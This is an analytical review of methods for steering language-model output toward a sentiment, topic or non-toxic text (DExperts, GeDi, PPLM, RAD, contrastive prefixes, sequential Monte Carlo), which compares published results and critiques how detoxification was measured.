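The ratio also doesn't account for the expert's confidence. A word with probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001 gets the same boost as one with 0.9 and 0.1, even though the expert gives the first word a very low probability. *CoGate* (2026) identifies this weakness in DExperts, FUDGE and similar methods. Its own method, designed for writing secure code, takes the expert's confidence into account.

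### DExperts on sentiment

Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, continue each one 25 times. They chose 5,000 neutral prompts, each with 12 or 13 positive continuations; 2,500 negative prompts, with none; and 2,500 positive prompts, with at least 24. They then steered new continuations of up to 20 tokens. They had trained the experts on fewer than 5,000 film reviews per class.

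The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier labelled with the target sentiment. "Opposing" prompts have the opposite sentiment to the target. Each cell gives the result for the positive target first, then the negative one.

| System | Neutral prompts | Opposing prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, large experts | 94% / 96% | 36% / 64% | 45.8 / 45.9 |
| DExperts, small experts | 95% / 96% | 32% / 55% | 42.1 / 39.9 |
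| GeDi | 86% / 91% | 27% / 60% | 58.4 / 84.1 |
| Expert alone | 80% / 76% | 44% / 38% | 64.3 / 65.1 |
| Anti-expert only | 61% / 66% | 4% / 6% | 46.0 / 44.2 |
| CTRL | 62% / 62% | 19% / 21% | 43.8 / 35.9 |
| PPLM | 53% / 61% | 9% / 10% | 142.1 / 181.8 |
| Plain GPT-2 | 50% / 50% | 0% / 1% | 29.3 |

DExperts performs best at steering neutral prompts towards either positive or negative text, even with experts of 124 million parameters, about a third the size of GeDi's guide. The expert alone is better at turning negative prompts positive, but Liu and colleagues observe that it steers almost every text towards films. The anti-expert alone works poorly because moving away from negative text does not reliably lead to positive text.

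Human judges compared 1,200 pairs of continuations. When the prompts were positive and the target sentiment was negative, they preferred DExperts for sentiment in 62% to 78% of comparisons with plain GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and a GPT-2 further trained on negative text. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment but was much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt.

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than turning them into class probabilities. The experiment only partly supports this, because they chose $\alpha$ from a trade-off curve measured on this task but ran GeDi with its published settings. PPLM was also so slow that they reused its settings from their toxicity experiments and tested it on a tenth of the prompts.

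The training data are a less likely explanation. The judging classifier and the experts were both trained on the Stanford collection of film reviews, and GeDi's guide on IMDb. But when Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on the Stanford reviews, its sentiment control got one or two points worse.

### Reward models as guides

FUDGE's classifiers were small LSTMs. Deng and Raffel wanted to use a pretrained transformer, which would be expensive if it had to reread the whole text for every candidate word. Their reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-2 small, reads only from left to right, so it can store its activations for the earlier text and process just the new word. The training loss is

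$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward after $t$ of the text's $l$ tokens and $\hat r$ is the label of the whole text. As in FUDGE, the best prediction for an opening is the average label of the texts that begin that way. The factor $t$ gives more weight to later predictions, when the outcome is clearer.

RAD adds $\beta$ times the reward to each candidate word's logit. At $\beta = 30$, a reward 0.1 higher makes a word about 20 times as likely relative to the other candidates.

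On the DExperts sentiment test, with 50 candidates and $\beta = 30$, 52% of RAD's continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 36% for DExperts. When steering positive prompts towards negative sentiment, both reached 64%. On neutral prompts, RAD scored 95% for the positive target and 93% for the negative one, so it has no clear lead there.

Its advantage in fluency is uncertain. Deng and Raffel report perplexities of 25.0 and 26.5 for RAD at this setting and took the figures for DExperts and GeDi from the earlier study. But they list plain GPT-2 at 11.4, while Liu and colleagues measured 29.3, so the two sets of numbers are not on the same scale. (They also print 25.83 for DExperts with a positive target, where the original has 45.83.)

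Deng and Raffel also used RAD to reduce toxicity in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. RAD worked less well on these models than on GPT-2 large, possibly because LLaMA and the reward model split text into tokens differently.

RAD still runs the reward model once per candidate token. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) replaced the reward model with a simpler one that needs one call per generated token, and found similar results on sentiment and toxicity. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) extends training on unfinished text to general reward models, so that the score of a partial answer matches the expected score of the finished one.

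Other recent papers address how strongly to steer the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calibrates the balance between a reward and a safety cost, which users of earlier methods had to tune by hand. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives users on-screen controls that adjust several attributes separately by changing next-word probabilities.

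### Correcting word-by-word guidance

A guide that blocks every negative sentence can still distort the output. In the earlier example, the base model continues "The film was" with "never" or "fun" equally often. It produces "never dull" in 45% of cases, "fun throughout" in 15% and a negative sentence in the other 40%. If the guide detects and blocks negative sentences only at their last step, the first word is still "never" or "fun" equally often, so half the results are "never dull" and half are "fun throughout". The exact conditional distribution would have 75% "never dull" and 25% "fun throughout".

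The error comes from rescaling the probabilities after each word. Once the program has chosen "fun", it blocks 70% of the continuations and scales up the rest without accounting for the ones it blocked.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* methods keep a record of this loss. They write several texts in parallel and repeat three steps:

1. Extend each text by a word, using the guide.
2. Multiply the text's weight by the share of probability that the guide let through. In the example, this is 0.9 after "never" and 0.3 after "fun".
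3. Draw a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, which duplicates promising ones and drops others.

The weights restore the ratio of 75 to 25. The result is approximate for a finite number of texts and approaches the exact distribution as that number grows. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to LLaMA-family models for tasks such as filling gaps in a text.

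Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested sequential Monte Carlo on code and other structured text, with ten texts in parallel. The full method raised accuracy on planning goals from 6% to 42% with Llama 3.1 8B, and on Python data-science tasks from 21% to 41% with Llama 3 70B. But much of the gain came from extra checks, such as running half-written programs on a test case. The weights alone raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% and made no significant difference on planning goals. They suggest that the distortion may be worse in ordinary prose, which they did not test.

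Word-by-word guidance would be exact if the guide rated each unfinished text by its expected final score, the average over continuations that FUDGE and RAD learn to approximate. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) combines this guidance with sequential Monte Carlo sampling by training a look-ahead function for use inside the sampler. It also derives bounds on how far a method's output is from the exact distribution, a distance that attribute relevance and perplexity do not measure.

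In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate the look-ahead for rules that a finite automaton can check, such as the format of a function call. Ordinary constrained decoding blocks only words that break the rule immediately, so a model can keep opening brackets until it has no room left to close them. Their method blocks every word after which no valid ending would fit in the remaining space. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four texts in parallel, this raised the share of valid function calls in JSON format from 95.3% to 100%.

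A second version also estimates how likely a valid ending is, using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model trained to imitate the base model. With eight texts in parallel, adding this estimate raised accuracy on database queries from 67.2% to 69.1%. With one text, and so no correction by resampling, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.2%. In a test with GPT-2 large, the estimate also improved sentences that had to contain given keywords.

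For attributes that no automaton can check, such as positive sentiment, Weng and colleagues use a hidden Markov model to calculate the expected attribute probability over all possible continuations. To make this calculation manageable, they replace the neural classifier with a simpler one that scores individual tokens, so the method loses some of the neural classifier's ability to judge a text as a whole.

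## The 2022 test of all three methods on one model

In the paper that introduced contrastive prefixes, Qian and colleagues compared them with PPLM and GeDi, running all three methods on GPT-2 medium with the same prompts. This removes two large differences between the original experiments. But one of the methods was their own, and they ran the released code for the other two with settings from the original papers instead of tuning it for the new conditions.

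Qian and colleagues took their prompts from the PPLM experiments and used each system to generate 45 completions of at most 50 tokens per prompt. They classified sentiment with a RoBERTa model trained on Yelp reviews and topic with another trained on news, and they measured perplexity with GPT-2 large. They also tried a baseline that involves no training, in which they put a guiding sentence, such as "This is a negative review:", before the prompt and let plain GPT-2 continue.

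### Sentiment and topic scores

| System | Negative target | Perplexity | Positive target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 43.8% | 13.6 | 56.2% | 13.6 |
| Guiding sentence | 71.6% | 15.5 | 74.4% | 15.4 |
| PPLM | 54.0% | 14.4 | 82.7% | 16.1 |
| GeDi | 96.7% | 151.5 | 96.0% | 105.6 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 79.9% | 14.3 | 83.3% | 14.0 |

GeDi has by far the highest relevance and by far the worst perplexity. Contrastive prefixes come second on relevance, and their perplexity is barely above that of plain GPT-2.

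Each percentage is based on 675 completions (45 for each of 15 prompts), so chance could shift it by three or four points, and by more if completions of the same prompt tend to be similar. The gap between PPLM and contrastive prefixes on positive sentiment could therefore be due to chance, but the 26-point gap on negative sentiment is much too large for that.

Averaged over the two targets, PPLM reached 68.4% with ten gradient updates per token, and the five-word guiding sentence reached 73.0%. The guiding sentence's score may be inflated, because it asks for a review and the classifier that judged the text was trained on reviews. The sentence can also leak into the text. One negative completion of "The book" describes itself as "the negative review, for lack of a better term".

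For topics, the guiding sentence was "The following is about" followed by the topic's name. The table gives averages over the four topics in the AG News collection.

| System | Topic relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 25.0% | 14.1 |
| Guiding sentence | 69.7% | 15.4 |
| GeDi | 96.4% | 119.1 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 91.6% | 22.7 |

Plain GPT-2 scores 25.0% because the classifier assigns every text to one of four topics, so the average over the four targets has to be 25% whatever GPT-2 writes. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, the guiding sentence scored 46.6%, compared with 90.3% for contrastive prefixes. Qian and colleagues give no GeDi result for that dataset.

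The paper leaves PPLM out of the topic test because PPLM steers towards topics with word lists, and its seven lists don't match the topics in AG News or DBpedia. The test could still have included PPLM, which also works with a trained classifier, as it does for sentiment. The news articles used to train the prefixes could have been used to train one. The paper compares all three methods only on sentiment and detoxification.

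### What human readers preferred

Qian and colleagues then drew 100 tasks at random from the sentiment results and 100 from the AG News results. In each task, three crowd workers saw a prompt with one completion from each system. Each worker picked the completion with the best language, ignoring factual errors, and the one that best fitted the target attribute, ignoring the quality of the writing. A majority vote decided each task.

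| System | Sentiment: best fit | Sentiment: best language | Topic: best fit | Topic: best language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding sentence | 29% | 38% | 17% | 29% |
| PPLM | 16% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| GeDi | 21% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 34% | 22% | 34% | 54% |

The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topics. For sentiment, this means two workers picked the same completion about 55% of the time, compared with 27% if they had chosen independently. Three workers can pick three different completions, which leaves no majority, and Qian and colleagues don't explain how they settled such cases.

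The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. If two systems win shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

Contrastive prefixes got 34% of the votes for sentiment and the guiding sentence got 29%. The margin of error on that 5-point difference is 16 points, so the experiment doesn't show which one people prefer. The lead of contrastive prefixes over GeDi is just short of significant, at 13 points with a margin of 14. Only their lead over PPLM is significant, at 18 points with a margin of 13.

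In the sentiment test, the guiding sentence scored highest on language. It clearly beat GeDi and narrowly beat contrastive prefixes, but its lead over PPLM was within the margin. In the topic test, contrastive prefixes clearly had the best language. GeDi led in fit by 15 points, but that was within the margin of 18.

In the topic test, workers' votes on language also disagreed with perplexity. Text written with the guiding sentence had lower perplexity (15.4 against 22.7), but workers preferred the language of contrastive prefixes almost twice as often. Perplexity doesn't penalise repetition, and when Qian and colleagues looked at the texts, they found that the guiding sentence led to more of it here than in the sentiment test.

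GeDi won only 21% of the votes for sentiment, although its relevance was 96% according to the classifier. This is partly because votes are split when several completions fit the target. If the classifier were always right and workers chose at random among the completions that fit, the relevance scores above imply that GeDi would win about 32% of tasks, contrastive prefixes 25%, the guiding sentence 22% and PPLM 20%. GeDi's actual share is 11 points lower, slightly more than chance would explain. Qian and colleagues suggest that workers who saw several equally good fits chose the better-written one, despite their instructions.

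Zhong and colleagues instead had three annotators rate texts one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. GeDi scored highest on relevance, with 3.38 against 2.77 for contrastive prefixes and 2.54 for PPLM. It scored lowest on fluency, with 2.60 against 3.63 for contrastive prefixes and 3.56 for PPLM. Readers apparently notice the sentiment in GeDi's text but don't choose it as the best example when something more readable is available.

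### Why GeDi was fluent in its own paper

GeDi produced fluent continuations of novels in the experiments of Krause and colleagues, but in this test one of its negative completions of "The book" includes the phrase "lack of evidence organs". The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could matter: prompt length, base model size, decoding method and how well the control strength suited the conditions.

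Qian and colleagues suggest prompt length as an explanation. Their sentiment prompts average 11.8 characters, while the book prompts had at least 150. A long prompt gives the base model more context to continue from. It may also weaken GeDi's weighting through length normalisation, if the prompt's tokens count towards the length.

Another experiment helps to separate the causes. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) used GeDi to steer only towards positive sentiment, with the same 15 prompts and base model, at a range of control strengths. Since the studies used different models to measure perplexity, the table compares GeDi with unsteered GPT-2 within each study. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the positive target.

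| Experiment | Base model | Prompts | GeDi's perplexity | Plain GPT-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues, greedy | 1.5 billion | long | 12.8 / 14.2 | 10.4 | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Krause and colleagues, top-p | 1.5 billion | long | 17.3 / 26.7 | 13.8 | 1.3 / 1.9 |
| Gu and colleagues, average of all strengths | 345 million | short | 51.0 | 41.7 | 1.2 |
| Gu and colleagues, best strength | 345 million | short | 58.5 | 41.7 | 1.4 |
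| Qian and colleagues | 345 million | short | 105.6 / 151.5 | 13.6 | 7.7 / 11.1 |

Gu and colleagues used short prompts and a small base model, and perplexity under GeDi rose by only 20 to 40%. These two conditions are clearly not enough to ruin GeDi's text.

How a model samples has a large effect on perplexity. On two other prompts, Gu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 21.8 for plain GPT-2 when it sampled from the 10 most likely tokens, 45.6 with 100 tokens and 58.0 with 200. Qian and colleagues don't state how they sampled. But their other sentiment systems trained on full data, and plain GPT-2, all had perplexities of 14 to 16, so sampling from more tokens could explain GeDi's figures only if GeDi alone did so. Even then, a two- to threefold increase would not account for GeDi's eight- to elevenfold gap.

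The remaining difference is the control strength. Gu and colleagues deliberately stopped raising it before the text degenerated. At their best setting, the average probability of positive sentiment assigned by a classifier was only 66%, compared with 51% for plain GPT-2. Qian and colleagues' settings raised relevance to 96%. Zhong and colleagues also steered strongly on these prompts, with an exponent of 160, and likewise got high relevance with very high perplexity. On short prompts with GPT-2 medium, GeDi seems to offer either mild control with fluent text or strong control with garbled text, although it achieved both strong control and fluency on long prompts with GPT-2 XL.

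In the 2022 test, Qian and colleagues used an exponent of 20, lower than the 30 that the published GeDi paper lists for its main sentiment experiment. The filter is a more likely cause than the exponent. Qian and colleagues set it to the published value of 0.7, and in Krause and colleagues' ablation the filter produced nearly all of the sentiment control. Gu and colleagues' formula for GeDi has an exponent but no filter, which would explain why an exponent of up to 120 had such a mild effect in their test.

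So the most plausible explanation is that settings suited to a large model and long prompts were too strong for a small model and short prompts. None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. The explanation also fits a result from GPT-2 large, a model of intermediate size. When Liu and colleagues ran GeDi on it with the published settings, GeDi's perplexity was two to three times that of the plain model.

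Some of the damage may also come from the software. Several GeDi samples from Qian and colleagues and from Zhong and colleagues end in long runs of exclamation marks. The exclamation mark is entry 0 in GPT-2's vocabulary, and programs often use 0 to fill unused positions, so these runs may be filler added after the model had ended its text.

### PPLM without its ranking step

The borrowed settings should have suited PPLM, because Dathathri and colleagues had chosen them for this base model and these prompts. But Qian and colleagues probably left out the step that ranks ten candidate passages. The sentiment settings listed by Dathathri and colleagues include the number of candidates and a threshold for discarding repetitive ones. Qian and colleagues omit these two values and repeat the other five.

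The results support the same conclusion. The 2022 test's average of 68.4% is closer to the PPLM paper's classifier score without ranking (64.4%) than to its score with ranking (78.8%), although the test used a different classifier. Zhong and colleagues used the same five settings and measured 69.1%.

The training data probably differed too. GeDi and the prefixes were trained on IMDb, while PPLM's released sentiment classifier was trained on the SST-5 film reviews, and Qian and colleagues don't mention retraining it. This probably didn't put PPLM at a disadvantage, since Krause and colleagues got weaker results when they trained its classifier on IMDb.

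The test therefore shows that contrastive prefixes control negative sentiment better than PPLM's gradient updates do, but not that they beat the full PPLM system, which also ranks completions. The other methods could use ranking too, so a fair test would either apply it to all the methods or leave it out entirely.

### Single settings and whole curves

Zhong and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they ran the three methods again with the same prompts and base model. They had to reimplement contrastive prefixes because the code was not public.

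| Method | Average sentiment relevance, Qian and colleagues | Sentiment relevance, Zhong and colleagues | Perplexity, Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 96.4% | 94.2% | 169.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 81.6% | 75.7% | 35.3 |
| PPLM | 68.4% | 69.1% | 34.9 |

The methods rank in the same order on relevance, and GeDi again leads but has very high perplexity. On AG News, too, GeDi had higher relevance than contrastive prefixes (94.3% against 88.5%) and higher perplexity (104.5 against 70.3). Contrastive prefixes' lead over PPLM shrank from 13 points to under 7. However, these results are for particular settings, and both teams ran GeDi at a very strong one.

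When a method's strength is adjustable, each setting gives a different trade-off between relevance and perplexity. Comparing two methods at one setting each shows that one is better only if it wins on both measures, and even then only at those settings. GeDi has higher relevance and worse perplexity than the others, so ranking it requires deciding how much fluency to give up for a gain in relevance. The experiment doesn't show whether a weaker setting would have given GeDi the relevance of contrastive prefixes with much less damage to fluency.

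Gu and colleagues measured such curves for four methods. They generated text at many strengths, fitted a straight line to the smooth part of each curve and used its slope to measure how much the text worsened as control increased. They also picked a best setting for each method, which was a point with sufficient control that lay far below the fitted line. These results are for positive sentiment on the 15 prompts, with sampling from the ten most likely tokens.

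| Method | Extra perplexity per 10 points of positivity | Positivity at best setting | Perplexity at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 12.7 | 76.2% | 62.2 |
| GeDi | 9.4 | 65.7% | 58.5 |
| DExperts | 6.8 | 74.1% | 51.2 |
| FUDGE | 5.4 | 72.9% | 48.6 |

Here PPLM controls sentiment more strongly than GeDi, the reverse of the 2022 result, even though the prompts and base model are the same. GeDi's slope is lower, but PPLM reaches a level of positivity that GeDi had not reached when Gu and colleagues stopped. At their best settings, DExperts and FUDGE do better than GeDi on both measures. A straight line summarizes a curve crudely, and it excludes the region of strong control where GeDi's text degrades badly, but it uses far more information than a single setting.

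Contrastive prefixes have no strength setting, so they give a single point to compare with the other methods' curves. A rough comparison across the two studies favours the prefixes, which raised positive relevance by 27 points while perplexity rose by about 3%. GeDi, at its best setting in Gu and colleagues' test, gained 15 points while perplexity rose by 40%. The two studies measured sentiment and perplexity with different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

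The curves themselves can also move. Gu and colleagues trace much of the loss of fluency to steering at the wrong moment. With a military topic and a high strength, PPLM continued "The potato" by calling it one of the world's first war weapons, because it forced a military word into a place where GPT-2 expected words like "crops" or "vegetables". Their remedy multiplies the strength at each step by

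$$f = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<t})$$

where $W$ is a list of words related to the attribute and $\tau$ is a threshold. Steering becomes stronger where the base model already gives these words a total probability above $\tau$, and weaker elsewhere. For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words, so the method steers hardest where GPT-2 is about to express an opinion of either kind. This cut GeDi's price from 9.4 to 5.3 points of perplexity per 10 points of positivity.

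Zhong and colleagues instead changed the guide's probabilities. Their method, Air-Decoding, compares the predictions of a positive and a negative prefix much as GeDi compares two control codes, but first replaces each probability $p$ with $-1/\ln p$, which brings large and small values closer together. In their example with "The painting", the class probability of "good" falls from 0.909 to 0.667 and that of "of" rises from 0.375 to 0.46. At an exponent of 20, this shrinks the advantage of "good" over "of" from a factor of 49 million to about 1,600. They used an exponent of 140, which makes even the smaller gap enormous, and they acknowledge that they haven't established why the change works so well. But with the same base model, prompts and sampling as in their GeDi run, Air-Decoding reached 96.8% relevance at a perplexity of 26.7.

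## Detoxification: one goal, several incompatible measurements

Detoxification means steering a model away from insults, threats, slurs and similar language. Dathathri et al., Krause et al., Qian et al. and Liu et al. each lowered toxicity in their own tests. But the tests used different prompts, judges and definitions of a toxic result, so GeDi's 16% in one paper and its 22% in another measure different things.

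### The usual benchmark

Most of the figures come from the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The score is the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic, not a measure of how offensive it is. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

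The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), Gehman's team took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic by themselves.

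In the standard test, a model continues each prompt 25 times. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Both describe the worst case, so they depend on how many continuations the model gets. If each continuation is toxic with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic text among $k$ is

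$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

For $q = 2.9\%$, this gives 25% with ten continuations and 52% with 25 continuations. These match the figures that Krause and colleagues (ten continuations) and Liu and colleagues (25 continuations) published for unsteered GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. The match is partly luck, since some prompts are riskier than others and the two teams used different sizes of GPT-2. But two equally toxic models can get very different scores if the number of continuations differs.

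### Prompts chosen to provoke

Dathathri and colleagues had four volunteers label passages as toxic or not, instead of using Perspective. The prompts included ten *adversarial triggers*, strings of mostly unrelated words that an algorithm had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. On these triggers, PPLM cut the share of toxic passages from 63.6% (318 of 500) to 4.6% (23 of 500), and toxicity fell sharply for every trigger.

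The other three prompts were ordinary words for ethnic or religious groups, and here the results were much weaker.

| Prompt | Toxic passages, GPT-2 | Toxic passages, PPLM | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |

None of these changes is significant. The last p-value appears to be for the wrong direction. The test is for a fall in toxicity, but toxicity rose, so the value should be about 0.64. Even with the three prompts combined, the drop from 15 toxic passages to 10 could easily be chance. Dathathri and colleagues write that PPLM works well on both kinds of prompt, but their data support this only for the triggers. And because the algorithm had tuned the triggers to unmodified GPT-2, almost any disturbance of the model's activations might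 weaken them. A control with random changes to the cache would have tested this.

PPLM ranked several passages for sentiment but not in this experiment, so later toxicity tests without ranking don't put it at a disadvantage.

Krause and colleagues looked for natural prompts that seem harmless but often lead to toxic text. They began with prompts that Perspective scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and that a second classifier labelled non-toxic. They used GPT-2 XL to generate 32 continuations of each prompt, then kept the 100 prompts with the most toxic continuations according to the second classifier. Three people then judged one new continuation per prompt from each system.

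| System | Toxic, top-p | Toxic, greedy | Fluency, top-p | Fluency, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 49% | 60% | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| PPLM | 30% | 28% | 4.19 | 4.41 |
| GeDi | 16% | 27% | 4.07 | 4.47 |
| Class-conditional model alone | not tested | 37% | not tested | 4.19 |

Both methods clearly reduced toxicity, with little effect on fluency. GeDi was significantly less toxic than PPLM with top-p sampling (p = 0.02), but with greedy decoding they differed by one text in a hundred. GeDi also lowered the toxicity of GPT-3 from 57% to 21%. These reductions are probably larger than a user would see on typical prompts, because the selection favoured prompts on which GPT-2 XL did badly.

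### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Krause and colleagues also ran an automatic test on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Of the 3,946 non-toxic prompts, 25% led to at least one toxic continuation out of ten with GPT-2 XL, 15% with PPLM and 4% with GeDi. Steering seemed to do little on the 1,054 toxic prompts, where the corresponding figures were 98%, 94% and 89%.

Krause and colleagues' figures for toxic prompts look too high. Gehman and colleagues found only 88% for GPT-2, even though they sampled 25 continuations per prompt, which gives more chances of a toxic one. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) quotes that result along with 49% for PPLM. One possible explanation is that Krause and colleagues scored the prompt together with the continuation, in which case steering could not have lowered the scores much.

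In the automatic test with greedy decoding, the class-conditional model was more toxic than GPT-2 XL on non-toxic prompts (10% against 5%). Human judges found it less toxic than GPT-2 XL on the trigger prompts. The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse when the prompts and judge change.

Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 large as the base model. They trained the DExperts anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic comments and the expert on 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

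| System | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
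| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity, with a modest increase in perplexity. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the anti-expert, and the non-toxic expert alone had little effect. This is the reverse of the result for sentiment. Detoxification only requires moving away from toxic text. Experts trained on only about 650 comments per class reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

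The human comparison gave a much smaller difference. Judges saw pairs of continuations for 120 of the prompts and rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The two results are compatible because, if about 3% of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, most random pairs contain two harmless texts, whereas the automatic score uses the most toxic of 25 continuations.

Qian and colleagues made the only comparison that includes contrastive prefixes. They took the prompts classed as "challenging" in RealToxicityPrompts and removed those that scored above 0.5, which left 203. GPT-2 medium generated 20 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each prompt. They report Perspective toxicity as a percentage, but don't say whether the percentage is the share of toxic texts or the average score.

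| System | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| Guiding sentence | 62.3% | 39.0 |
| Ordinary prefixes | 51.7% | 78.7 |
| PPLM | 30.0% | 148.5 |
| GeDi | 20.5% | 166.0 |
| Contrastive prefixes, full data | 21.7% | 85.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 1,000 texts per class | 31.1% | 69.2 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 24 texts per class | 18.8% | 95.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes, no labels | 17.6% | 100.2 |

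Contrastive prefixes trained on the full data beat PPLM on both measures and match GeDi's toxicity at about half its perplexity. Ordinary prefixes barely help, which fits the result for the non-toxic expert, since examples of acceptable comments don't teach a model what to avoid. The guiding sentence "This is a non-toxic comment:" made matters worse, perhaps because the word "toxic" influenced GPT-2 more than the "non" in front of it.

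Oddly, 24 training texts gave lower toxicity than 1,000, and training without labels gave the lowest of all. Among the four contrastive versions, lower toxicity always came with higher perplexity, meaning the text was further from what GPT-2 would normally write. Some of that is unavoidable if an insult is the most predictable continuation, but some of the text may also be less coherent. High perplexity doesn't guarantee low toxicity, since ordinary prefixes raised perplexity to 78.7 and left toxicity above 50%. Nobody rated these texts by hand, so the experiment can't distinguish polite text from garbled text.

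### The same method in six papers

All of these studies include PPLM, so comparing them shows how much its results depend on the test. The figures for non-toxic prompts are toxicity probabilities.

| Study | Base model | Prompts | Judge | Unsteered | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | adversarial triggers | people | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| Dathathri and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | names of groups | people | 10.0% | 6.7% |
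| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 | non-toxic | Perspective, 25 texts | 48% | 17% |
| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | non-toxic | Perspective, 10 texts | 25% | 15% |
| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | natural triggers, top-p | people | 49% | 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 large | non-toxic | Perspective, 25 texts | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4-billion-parameter model | non-toxic | Perspective, 25 texts | 44% | 25% |
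| Qian and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | challenging | Perspective, 20 texts | 57.4% | 30.0% |

Depending on the study, PPLM removes nearly all toxicity, about half of it or none. The sharpest conflict is between Gehman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, measure and number of continuations. In Liu and colleagues' study, PPLM changed the text, raising perplexity from 25 to 33, but did not make it less toxic. They had retrained PPLM's classifier to fit the larger model. The step size may also have needed adjusting, as Krause and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL, but no experiment settles whether it did.

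The ranking of methods within studies is more stable. GeDi was less toxic than PPLM in all three papers that compared them, though by a negligible margin in the human test with greedy decoding. DExperts beat GeDi in the DExperts paper, and contrastive prefixes tied with GeDi in the contrastive prefixes paper. None of these studies compares DExperts with contrastive prefixes, and their scores of 12.8% and 21.7% come from different prompts and base models.

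### When the judge is wrong

All four methods learned about toxicity from labelled comments that Jigsaw released, and most of the tests scored output with Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier. A method can therefore score well by learning the same mistakes that Perspective makes. The further-trained GPT-2 in the DExperts table is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues used Perspective both to choose its training text and to score its output.

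Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested how far Perspective's scores can be trusted after a model has been detoxified. The team included Sumanth Dathathri, first author of the PPLM paper. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web-text dataset, and compared three detoxification methods: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output, and PPLM. The output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier labelled safe, or the least toxic if none was.

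This simple filter reduced toxicity far more than PPLM did. On non-toxic prompts, it lowered toxicity probability from 44% to 5%, compared with 25% for PPLM. On toxic prompts, it lowered the probability from 87% to 31%, compared with 76% for PPLM. Combining all three remedies lowered it to 1% on non-toxic prompts.

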